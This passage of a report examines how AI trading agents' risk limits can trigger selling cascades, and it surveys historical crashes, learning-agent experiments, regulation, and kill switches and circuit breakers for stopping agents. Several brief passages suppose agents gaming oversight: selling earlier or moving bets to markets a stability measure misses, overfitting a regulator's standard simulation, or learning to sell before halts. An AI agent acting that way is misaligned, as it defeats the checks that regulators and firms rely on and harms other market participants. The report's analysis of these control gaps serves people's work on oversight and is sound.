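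Pausing is therefore safer than selling for an agent that only holds shares, but it can do just as much harm when other traders rely on the agent to buy. Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, as well as collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He was speaking at a quantitative finance seminar hosted by Deutsche Bank (etnet, 2026, *《外圍焦點》英倫銀行金融政策委員會委員發表講話*).

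### Risk limits that create risk

A limit on value at risk can make an agent sell before it has lost anything. Suppose an owner allows a loss of more than £10,000 on only one day in twenty. If a share's daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the agent can hold about £608,000 of it. If the standard deviation rises to 2%, the agent can hold only about £304,000 and has to sell half. Its sales move the price and raise the volatility that every other agent measures, which reduces the amount their own limits allow them to hold.

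In a 2004 model by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, as Kohli summarises it, value-at-risk limits make prices more volatile when all traders face them. The risk estimate assumes that volatility doesn't depend on what traders do, but part of it comes from traders responding to the estimate. Enkhsaikhan and Jo's agent never broke its value-at-risk limit in testing, but it traded in a market where nobody reacted to it, so the test can't show what would happen if most of the market used the same method.

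In a 2012 model, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos traced crashes to borrowing. The funds in the model follow a sensible strategy of buying an asset when it is underpriced, and they cause no unusual crashes when they don't borrow. A fund that borrows buys more as the price falls, until it reaches its bank's leverage limit. If the price falls again, the fund has to sell when the asset is cheapest, and other funds have to sell at the same time. Each bank's limit makes that bank safer, but together the limits force funds to sell when they would otherwise buy.

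In the same model, investors moved their money to the funds that borrowed more, because these earned more in good times, so competition made the market more fragile. Crashes also got worse when banks tied the leverage limit to recent volatility, although this sounds more prudent. Funds borrowed more in calm periods and had to sell faster when volatility rose. Li, Huang and Tam's adaptive filter has the same pattern, since it became looser in rising markets and stricter in falling ones.

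### Currencies, 1987 and 2007

The best evidence on stop-losses themselves comes from currency markets. Osler found that customers' stop-loss orders cluster near round numbers. In a 2005 paper on price cascades, she reported that exchange rates moved unusually fast once they reached levels where these orders tend to cluster. The effect was larger and lasted longer than at levels where take-profit orders cluster. This difference would be expected if stops were setting off other stops, because stop-losses trade in the direction of a price move, while take-profit orders trade against it. A shared preference for round numbers was enough to make the stops cluster, even if their owners didn't communicate or share a strategy.

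In 1987, many US investors used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fall to keep a portfolio above a set floor. The drawdown strategy of Grossman and Zhou, described under the cost of restraint, works similarly. Suppose an account of £100 has a floor of £80, and the investor holds three times the £20 surplus, or £60, in shares. If shares fall 10%, the holding is worth £54 and the account £94. The surplus is now £14, so the formula allows only £42 of shares and the investor sells £12.

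According to Kohli, portfolio insurance formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987, and a handful of institutions accounted for a large share of the selling. The formulas relied on someone buying at close to the last price. Gennotte and Leland argued in 1990 that the sales did extra damage because other traders couldn't tell them from sales by people with bad news. Buyers would have had less reason to stay away if they had known the orders came from a formula. Share prices also fell sharply in countries with little portfolio insurance, so the formulas can't explain the whole crash.

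In August 2007, the losses fell mostly on quantitative funds, which use statistical models to buy some shares and sell others short, while the market as a whole barely moved. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably closed its positions quickly, which hurt other funds with similar positions and led them to cut theirs too. Prices rebounded sharply within days, so funds that had cut their positions missed a rebound that helped others recover part of their losses.

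Many of these funds were market-neutral, like the pairs-trading agent in Petre-Luca's thesis. This protected them from a general fall in share prices but not from the effects of each other's trades. A firm that tests its agent only against past market crashes could easily miss this risk, because it depends on who else holds the same positions.

Traders can also amplify a fall without causing a crisis. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England said market intelligence suggested that hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to a fall in French government bond prices. The spillover to other markets was limited. In July, the Bank had warned that leverage and similar bets on rising prices could amplify a fall in shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Both cases concern investors in general, not learning agents.

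### Can agents learn to run?

In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested whether learning agents would all rush to withdraw from a fund at once. One of the four authors works there, but the paper doesn't represent the bank's views.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them are AI agents that choose whether to redeem (cash in) their share now or stay. An agent that redeems gets 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so redemptions hurt the investors who stay. If $W$ agents redeem, each remaining share pays

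$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$

where $\theta$ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.4, so an agent should stay. If the other 29 redeem, staying pays only 0.92, so it should join them. Both outcomes make sense once everyone expects them. This is true whenever $\theta$ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range everyone should redeem, and above it everyone should stay.

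Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, the table-based method from the collusion experiments, and trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 runs. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which received a description of the game and made a single choice. Each of the thirty investors was a separate copy of the model with the same instructions.

Both the Q-learners and the language models behaved as theory predicts when the economy was clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at the same value of $\theta$. The language models split between redeeming and staying because identical copies formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

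The researchers then added default risk. With probability $\theta$ the fund paid as much as it could, and otherwise it paid nothing. The average payment stayed the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners redeemed together even when the economy was strong, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the study.

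The reason is similar to the "artificial stupidity" that Dou and colleagues found. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so staying pays 2 four times in five and otherwise nothing. An agent starts with the correct estimate of the average payment from staying, 1.6, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. After five defaults in a row, the estimate is 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems and rarely tries staying again. Its redemptions also lower the payment to agents that stay, which lowers their estimates too.

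In the collusion experiments, learned caution raised both agents' profits at other people's expense, but here it hurts the agents as well as the fund. They learned something like a stop-loss without being given one, and they used it too early. A firm that checks only the written limits on its agent would miss a learned limit like this.

The experiment greatly simplifies a market. It has no order book, the agents have only two choices, and the Q-learners start with no knowledge of the game. The researchers also tested only one language model, and a newer one might form different beliefs. The result is good evidence that the training method matters, because both kinds of agent faced the same payoffs, but it doesn't show how often a run would happen among the trading agents that firms use.

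### Common rules matter more than common opinions

Kohli's simulation comes closer to a stock market, but its agents follow fixed rules and don't learn. Each client has an agent that uses one of a few language models to form opinions about 20 shares. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises. Three in ten halve their holdings when the client's drawdown passes 15%. The simulated market draws on US share returns from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades move prices.

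Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall it caused was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once pushed the market down roughly one and a half to two times as far as an older type of automated adviser with the same market views, which reviewed clients monthly on different days. These figures are averages over three simulation runs, and some have wide margins of error.

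Concentrating the agents on one language model did not increase market-wide selling. The agents' opinions mostly led them to move money from one share to another, while their risk rules made them sell everything at once. Concentration did make the market fall further when a model made a mistake. The same burst of false bad news pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached a provider with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers.

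Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 decline, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them. Ordinary volatility hardly changed. In one ten-year simulation, it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. A regulator who watched only volatility would probably not notice the risk.

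The Bank of England is running its own tests. In a letter published in April 2026, Breeden said they would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs in stressed markets (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). In a June speech, she said the Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on simulation methods to find out which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. Computer Weekly's account of the speech gives no design or results, so the work isn't yet evidence for or against the worry.

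At the start of April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly. Federal Reserve governor Barr also mentioned herd-like behaviour among AI models as a possible danger, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

### Could learning agents make prices steadier?

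A cascade happens only when there are too few buyers to absorb the sales. Suppose that in the market with stops between 1% and 11%, four other agents buy for each percentage point that the price falls, and each purchase raises the price by as much as a sale lowers it. There are then six net sales per point instead of ten, and the 2% shock grows to a fall of about 2.9% instead of 6%. In normal times, Hall's Val would be one of these buyers, because it buys an asset when the price is below the asset's value.

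Learning could also lead agents to behave differently from each other. *Emergence from Emergence* (2025) simulated a market in which agents had different preferences and learned from experience. The agents came to act in different ways, and prices generally followed the asset's underlying value. The simulated prices resembled real ones more closely than in versions with only learning or only different preferences. But a market whose prices normally follow value can still crash when its buyers run out of money.

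The disagreement among identical language models in Anand and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Agents that disagree won't all leave at once, but their collective behaviour is hard to predict. The disagreement also disappeared once each agent received slightly different private information about the economy. The agents then agreed on how to treat weak news and chose at a similar threshold. Giving agents different data is therefore not a reliable way to keep their actions different.

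Agents may also vary less than their number suggests. Kohli estimates that the opinions of millions of agents vary only as much as those of about two independent investors, because clients share a few language models and those models tend to agree. Spreading the clients evenly over many providers would raise the equivalent number of investors to 3.5 at most. He also cites research in which language models' forecasts followed recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts did. If agents expect a fall to continue, fewer of them will buy.

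The main difficulty is that the buyers have limits too. Val can steady prices only while its owner's risk rules let it buy. If those rules cap its leverage or its drawdown, a large fall in prices forces it to sell, as happened to the value funds in Thurner and colleagues' model. Agents that normally trade very differently can still share the same emergency rule.

### Spreading the stops

The most direct remedy is to move the stops apart. In the invented market, the 100 stops must be spread over more than eight percentage points to prevent a runaway cascade. If they lie between 1% and 17%, the 2% shock grows to a 3% fall.

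Someone then has to accept a stop at 17%, which may be more than they can afford to lose. The owners also have an incentive to undo the arrangement, because in the cascade that ends at 6%, an agent with a stop at 2% sells at a much better price than one with a stop at 5.5%. Each owner wants to sell slightly before everyone else, and if they all tighten their stops, the stops end up close together. A regulator could allocate the stops, or firms could draw them at random each month so that no client is always last. A random draw also makes it harder for an agent like Flo to find the stops.

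Learning may make it harder to keep agents' stops different. If many firms choose their stop by testing it on the same price history, they will probably find the same best value. Telling the agents to use different stops would then slightly reduce each firm's performance on its own backtest.

### Selling more slowly

Slow selling gives buyers time to arrive. In a simple version of Kohli's model, 5% of the price impact fades each day. If an agent spreads a sale evenly over $H$ days, its largest effect on the price, compared with selling at once, is

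$\frac{1 - 0.95^H}{0.05H}$

Over ten days this is about 80%, and over twenty days 64%. Applying the ten-day figure to the evenly spread stops would reduce the final fall from 6% to roughly 3.8%. Even twenty days isn't quite enough for the packed stops. Each sale now lowers the price by 0.051%, so with twenty stops per point, each round of selling is still slightly larger than the last. All 100 agents still sell, but the price falls by 7% instead of 10%.

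The owner bears the risk of a further fall while the agent waits. An agent that sells slowly when its rivals sell fast also gets the worst prices, so selling slowly has the same weakness as a voluntary market stability limit. And if the bad news is true, selling slowly only delays a fall that will happen anyway.

Kohli tested a combination of three changes to the agents' rules: different settings for different agents, slower selling, and a breaker on the agents' participation in trading. Together they reduced his measure of damage by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Different settings worked better than slower selling for rules based on volatility, but worse for rules based on drawdown. His simplified theory had predicted the reverse, so a regulator should be wary of choosing a remedy from theory alone. Spreading clients over more language-model providers made almost no difference, and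 adding random noise to the agents' opinions made matters worse.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one unreviewed model in which nobody tries to trade ahead of the slow sellers. In the replay of 2020, a package of such changes cut the agents' extra damage from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, but the margin of error on the second figure was also about 2.5 points.

### Larger buffers

Moving the stops further from the current price makes a cascade rarer but not smaller. If the first of the closely spaced stops is at 3% instead of 1%, a 2% shock triggers no selling, but a 3.1% shock would still set off a cascade that ends in an 11.1% fall.

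For a fund with borrowed money, the buffer is the fall it can absorb before the lender steps in. With the lender's 15% minimum from earlier, the figures are:

| Leverage | Price fall before the lender demands cash | Profit on £10,000 from a 4% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | £2,000 |
| 3 | 21.6% | £1,200 |
| 2 | 41.2% | £800 |

Cutting leverage from five to three reduces profit by 40% and more than triples the buffer. It also weakens any cascade that does start. After a 1% fall in price, a fund that keeps its leverage at three sells about 2% of its holding, compared with about 4% for a fund that keeps it at five.

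A buffer helps only if the agent can use it. If the owner's rule requires a minimum amount of spare cash, the agent has to sell as soon as a loss takes it below that amount, so the minimum works like another stop-loss. The rule should let the buffer shrink during a crisis and give the agent time to rebuild it. Lenders, however, tend to raise their requirements when prices become volatile.

### Paying an agent to care about stability

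Instead of changing the limits, a designer could add a market-stability term to the reward. This term is the penalty described earlier, applied to behaviour that harms the market.

Hall has called financial markets an obvious testing ground for balancing profit against the public good, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*. A term for the public good is easy to add to an agent's objective, but the designer has to decide what counts as harm, and the obvious measures are poor. Penalising an agent for any price fall it causes would discourage it from selling an overpriced asset. Penalising it whenever the market is volatile would mostly penalise it for volatility it didn't cause.

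A better measure would count only the part of a fall that later reverses, since that part probably came from a shortage of buyers rather than bad news. It would have identified the selling of August 2007 as harmful. But it requires waiting for the rebound, which is possible in training but not when an agent must decide on a live trade.

Kohli proposes an index for regulators that combines market volatility, price impact and the agents' total trading, including how much they sell after prices fall. In 240 simulated economies, the index calculated from the first half of each simulation explained 56% of the differences in damage in the second half. The concentration of language-model providers explained none of them. Platforms could calculate the trading totals without revealing any client's trades. But the index measures the fragility of the whole group, so it can't determine what any one agent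 should pay.

### How much of the harm is one agent's?

In the cascade that ends at a 6% fall, fifty agents have sold, and each sale lowered the price by 0.08%. One answer is that each agent caused 0.08 points of the fall, which adds up to the 4 points that the selling caused.

Without one of the fifty agents, say the one with a stop at 3%, the final fall would be 5.6%, so its presence made the fall 0.4 points larger. This is five times its direct effect, because its sale also triggered the stops of four other agents. But if each of the fifty is responsible for 0.4 points, their shares add up to 20 points, although the selling caused only 4.

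The larger figure is the right one for changing an agent's behaviour, because it measures what would happen if that agent didn't sell. The smaller one is better for dividing up the cost of a crash. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could have joined the market. The agents' shares then add up to the total, but the calculation requires thousands of simulated markets and knowledge of every agent's private stops.

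Trading records alone can't easily show whether an agent's limits make the market less stable. If the price has a daily standard deviation of 1%, detecting an effect of 0.08% with reasonable confidence takes about 625 comparable days. A simulator avoids this problem because the designer can run the same shock with and without the agent and measure the difference between the two price falls. The result would be only as good as the simulator's assumptions about how other firms' agents react.

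A firm can get a cruder measure without a simulator by calculating from its own records how much its agent tends to sell after a 1% fall. The whole market's reaction is the sum of individual reactions, so this figure is the agent's contribution to the feedback. But an agent trained to keep the figure low could learn to sell a day earlier, on weaker signs of trouble, or to make the same bet in another market the measure doesn't cover.

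### Who would pay?

If the agent with the stop at 3% agrees not to sell, its owner loses 5.6% instead of about 3%, which costs the owner an extra 2.6% of the holding. The fifty agents that still hold their shares at the end of the original cascade are each better off by 0.4%, or 20% of one holding in total, which is enough to compensate the owner more than seven times over.

That sum overstates the benefit, because investors who would have bought at the lower price lose a bargain. The holders still gain enough to make a deal worthwhile, but they can't arrange one because they don't know which agent held back and each would prefer the others to pay.

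The owner therefore bears the cost unless someone changes who pays. A regulator could charge every firm according to its agent's effect in a standard simulated crash. Rivals would face the same rule, and firms would have a reason to compete on how little their agents disturb the market when they exit. However, firms would then train their agents to do well in that particular simulation. An exchange could instead pay firms whose agents keep buying when prices fall, much as exchanges already reward some traders for quoting prices. The payment would have to depend on what the agent does during the fall. Otherwise, the exchange would be paying firms in calm markets for a promise that their agents' risk limits might prevent them from keeping.

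## Can firms, exchanges and regulators stop an agent from outside?

Firms, exchanges and regulators can stop an agent's orders, because every order on an ordinary exchange passes through other people's computers before it trades. Stopping the agent before it does serious damage is harder, and blocking its orders doesn't remove the positions it already holds.

Suppose an agent that should sell 1,000 shares develops a fault and tries to sell 100,000. A separate program at the firm checks each order first and blocks any over 5,000 shares, so it stops this one. But if the fault makes the agent repeat its 1,000-share order a hundred times, each order is within the limit. The program catches this only if it also adds up recent orders and limits the total, for example to 10,000 shares a minute.

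If the firm's limits don't catch the problem, someone at the firm can use its kill switch, which cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones. A firm that isn't a member of the exchange trades through a broker, which also sets limits. A broker that lets this client sell at most £200,000 of shares a day would stop the agent after about twenty orders.

Exchanges provide the next check, through a system called limit up-limit down. For shares in most large US companies, it forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. This stops a sudden collapse but not a gradual one, because the band moves with the price. A share that fell steadily by 1% a minute would never reach the edge, and after an hour it would be down 45%.

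A market-wide circuit breaker pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. One faulty agent would rarely trigger the breaker. Even if it halved the share price of a company that makes up 1% of the index, the index would fall by only 0.5%.

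| Control | What it responds to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's pre-trade limits | Price and size of orders, totals over time | Bad trades within the limits |
| Firm's kill switch | A decision by staff or an alarm | Everything before that decision |
| Broker's limits | The client's orders through that broker | The same client's orders elsewhere |
| Exchange's price band | The price of one share | A steady fall |
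| Market-wide circuit breaker | A share index | Damage to a few companies |

The firm knows the most about its agent, but it profits from the agent's trading. The exchange has no stake in any one agent's profit, but its last two controls respond only after prices have moved.

### What the law requires

The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires firms to have price collars, which block orders too far from a set price, and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must also switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would stop the agent that keeps selling 1,000 shares.

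Article 12 requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. This requirement doesn't cover orders that have already traded. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Under Article 14, it must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and Article 16 requires its monitoring system to raise alerts within five seconds.

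RTS 6 applies to learning agents because the EU definition of algorithmic trading covers any program that decides details of orders with little or no human involvement. Article 5 requires a firm to test an algorithm before using it or making a "substantial update", but an agent that learns a little every night could change completely over a year without any one night's change looking substantial. A firm can avoid this problem by freezing the policy and testing each new version before it trades.

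In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for sharing some duties with another broker. It therefore can't rely on a client's assurance that its agent has learned to stay within limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

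The US rule doesn't mention a kill switch. Neither text sets numerical limits, so a firm chooses its own maximum order size and has to justify it to its regulator. A limit high enough never to interrupt profitable trading may also be too high to stop a costly mistake.

Recent changes have mostly added guidance and duties around these rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their computer systems and report serious failures. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that badly designed rewards could lead AI agents to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. According to Legal 500, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are especially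 useful because a blocked order doesn't show up in public prices.

### 6 May 2010: a limit on volume alone

The US regulators' joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes a large investor's program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, began at 2:32 p.m. The program limited only its pace, aiming to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

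The program aimed to sell 900 contracts for every 10,000 traded in the previous minute, so its target rose with volume. Volume surged, partly because fast traders were passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading still raised the program's target. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas earlier that year the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount using a method that took price and time into account.

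At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds to prevent a further cascade. By then, buy orders in the book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The program kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, even as prices recovered, so the pause may have worked by giving buyers time to return. A single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the sequence of events fits that explanation well.

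The pause didn't cover individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, some at a penny or less. US exchanges adopted today's price bands after this crash. A minimum price or a longer selling period in the program would have provided a safeguard much earlier.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an effective stop

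On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital updated the software on its order router but missed one of eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the update reused a setting that had once controlled an old trading function, and on the eighth server that setting switched the old function back on.

The old function was meant to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting the old function, which still had its stopping rule but no longer received the count that would trigger it. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, built up about $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, and lost over $460 million.

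Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the orders going out, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

In their first attempt at a repair, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so the old function started running there too. The firm had no written procedure for this kind of emergency. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

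The sooner someone used a working kill switch, the smaller the loss would have been. A hard constraint on the account's total position could have stopped the trading without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

### Citigroup: a block on part of a mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK regulators' 2024 penalty notices, he typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

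Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion order. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, that program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, about 24 times what he had meant to sell.

A pop-up window had shown him 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and he could dismiss them all at once. The regulators criticised the firm for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and fined it about £61.6 million in total.

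The selling program worked slowly enough that the trader could cancel it when less than 1% of what reached it had traded. The case is also a reason to check totals as well as individual orders, because a limit on each share can allow many orders that are absurd together. A warning that the sender can dismiss is closer to a penalty than to a hard constraint, and a language model placing the order could probably dismiss it as easily as a person could.

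### When traders can see a halt coming

A halt can also change what traders do before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300 index of large companies. A 5% move paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the mechanism's first day in use, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the same falls happened so early that the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total. China's securities regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. It said that some investors had traded early as the index neared the threshold, and that this made the index reach it faster.

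Suppose an investor can sell now at a cost of 2% or wait. If there is a 40% chance that the market will close before they sell, and closure would cost them 6% on average, waiting has an expected cost of 2.4%, so selling now is better. But the sale lowers the price and makes closure more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show that a circuit breaker can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it, even when nobody panics. Their model has optimistic and pessimistic investors who all maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, the goal behind the Kelly criterion. While the market is open, optimists can safely borrow to buy shares, because they can sell as the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, and a low enough reopening price would ruin anyone with debt. Optimists therefore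 have to sell shares to repay their loans before the halt, and the price has to fall far enough for pessimists to buy those shares.

Suppose a share is worth £10.00 if trading continues, and closure would lower its price by 30p. With a 10% chance of closure, it trades at about £9.97. Then bad news lowers its value by 10p and raises the chance of closure to 50%. The share now trades at £9.90 minus 15p, or £9.75. The 10p of bad news has lowered the price by 22p, which also moves it closer to the threshold for closure.

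The model's results match this pattern. The circuit breaker tends to lower prices before any halt, and volatility rises sharply near the threshold. But Chen and colleagues find that a halt can still leave investors better off if much of their trading is irrational speculation, and worse off if they mainly trade to share risk.

The circuit breaker caused only part of the fall in China. Investors were also worried about a weak economy, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the circuit breaker was poorly designed. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to do it at once. In the US, the next threshold after 7% is 13%, and reaching it triggers another pause instead of closing the market.

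### Evidence that halts help

The US system had its main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell 7% and triggered the first pause on four days:

| Date | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold, although it came close on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the pauses appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

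Its members helped to design and run the system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without the pauses. Governments and central banks were also announcing support at the time. Still, the market didn't fall straight from the first threshold to the second, as it had in China. A short pause with a wide gap before the next threshold therefore looks much safer than one that leaves traders expecting the market to close.

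This evidence could apply less well if agents came to dominate trading. A person can use a 15-minute pause to read the news and reconsider, but an agent with a frozen policy and unchanged inputs will make the same decision when the market reopens. The pause would then help only by giving other buyers time to arrive or the agents' owners time to step in. Agents trained in simulators that include halts could also learn to sell before a halt begins.

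### Breeden's question

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails against faulty AI, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that "would limit or stop trading market-wide". She raised this as a question for the Bank's simulation work to explore, without proposing a rule. She also listed the questions of whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

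She also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day would take almost 28 hours, even at ten seconds each. More reviewers could share the work, but people who approve thousands of routine orders may start dismissing warnings, as the Citigroup trader did. It makes more sense for people to set the limits, approve unusual orders and decide when to restart.

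Seers described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In her April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) disputed the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". The letter had already raised the idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

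On 30 September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). He wanted powerful AI systems to be understood and controlled before anyone turned to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). He was discussing a switch for powerful AI systems in general rather than one for trading, so his remarks don't settle Breeden's question.

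Later statements were cautious about new rules. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI yet, and Hall didn't call for new regulation in his November speech, Legal 500 reports. But in June the chief executive had said that legislation "will never keep up" and that the regulator might act before the law does, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

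In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that important financial functions still made only limited use of agents, but it wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter also reports that Project Logos, the Bank's joint simulation work, now studies AI agents acting as portfolio managers. At the press conference for the November report, Bailey called for countries, including China, to cooperate on testing AI models before and after release (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank has therefore put more effort into testing and understanding agents than into designing a market-wide switch. Starting with testing is sensible because a switch needs a definition of the fault that should trigger it.

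### Detecting a shared fault before prices move

When many agents sell at once, they may share a fault, or they may all be right about bad news. Suppose bad news makes agents sell together on 20 days a year, while a shared fault does so once every five years. An alarm that catches every fault but also goes off on 5% of the news days would produce one false alarm a year and one real alarm every five years. Five out of six alarms would be false, and each false alarm would stop investors from reacting to real news.

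Waiting to see whether prices bounce back would take too long. Exchanges could instead look for technical signs that bad news wouldn't normally produce, such as many firms suddenly sending duplicate or rejected orders. This would have suited Knight's fault, but it wouldn't catch a group of agents that send valid orders based on the same wrong conclusion.

A regulator or model provider could run test copies of widely used models on made-up market news for which the correct response is known. If an updated model treated a harmless announcement as a disaster, firms could withdraw it before it traded. Such tests would miss faults that depend on an owner's prompt, data or limits, but they would cost little to add to a control that acts on prices.

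### Which orders come from AI?

A switch that stops only AI trading works only if AI orders can be distinguished from others. EU law already requires exchanges to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms and which algorithm created each one. But an algorithm's label doesn't show whether the algorithm learned its policy or follows fixed rules, or which language model it uses.

A language model may recommend a sale, a person may approve it, and an ordinary algorithm may split it into pieces. In the UK survey, agents that support human decisions are much more common than agents with broad autonomy. A switch limited to autonomous agents would therefore miss many trades that depend on the same model, while a switch that defined agents broadly would stop ordinary execution programs that are working properly.

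According to Business Quarter, the Bank's committee thinks firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for and what authority it had. A useful label for trades would also name the model and its version. A firm with a faulty agent would have reason to omit the label, so exchanges would need to check labels against the firm's records.

Switching off the model at its provider would avoid having to label orders, but it can cut off far more users than intended. In 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company couldn't separate those users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

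In finance, a shutdown like that could disable research, customer service and risk checks along with the faulty trading. Lewis Silkin reports that in the UK survey, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of relationships with such providers, and only a minority of firms had tested plans for leaving a provider. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* warned that losing a model could disrupt firms' work overnight.

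Legislators have nevertheless proposed such powers. US bills introduced since July 2026 would force developers to restrict or shut down dangerous models, though none had become law when ITPro's article was published. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that the UK government rejected a similar last-resort power in September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in the UK wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That objection is weaker against a trading switch, because a UK exchange can refuse an order wherever the model runs.

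### Open hedges

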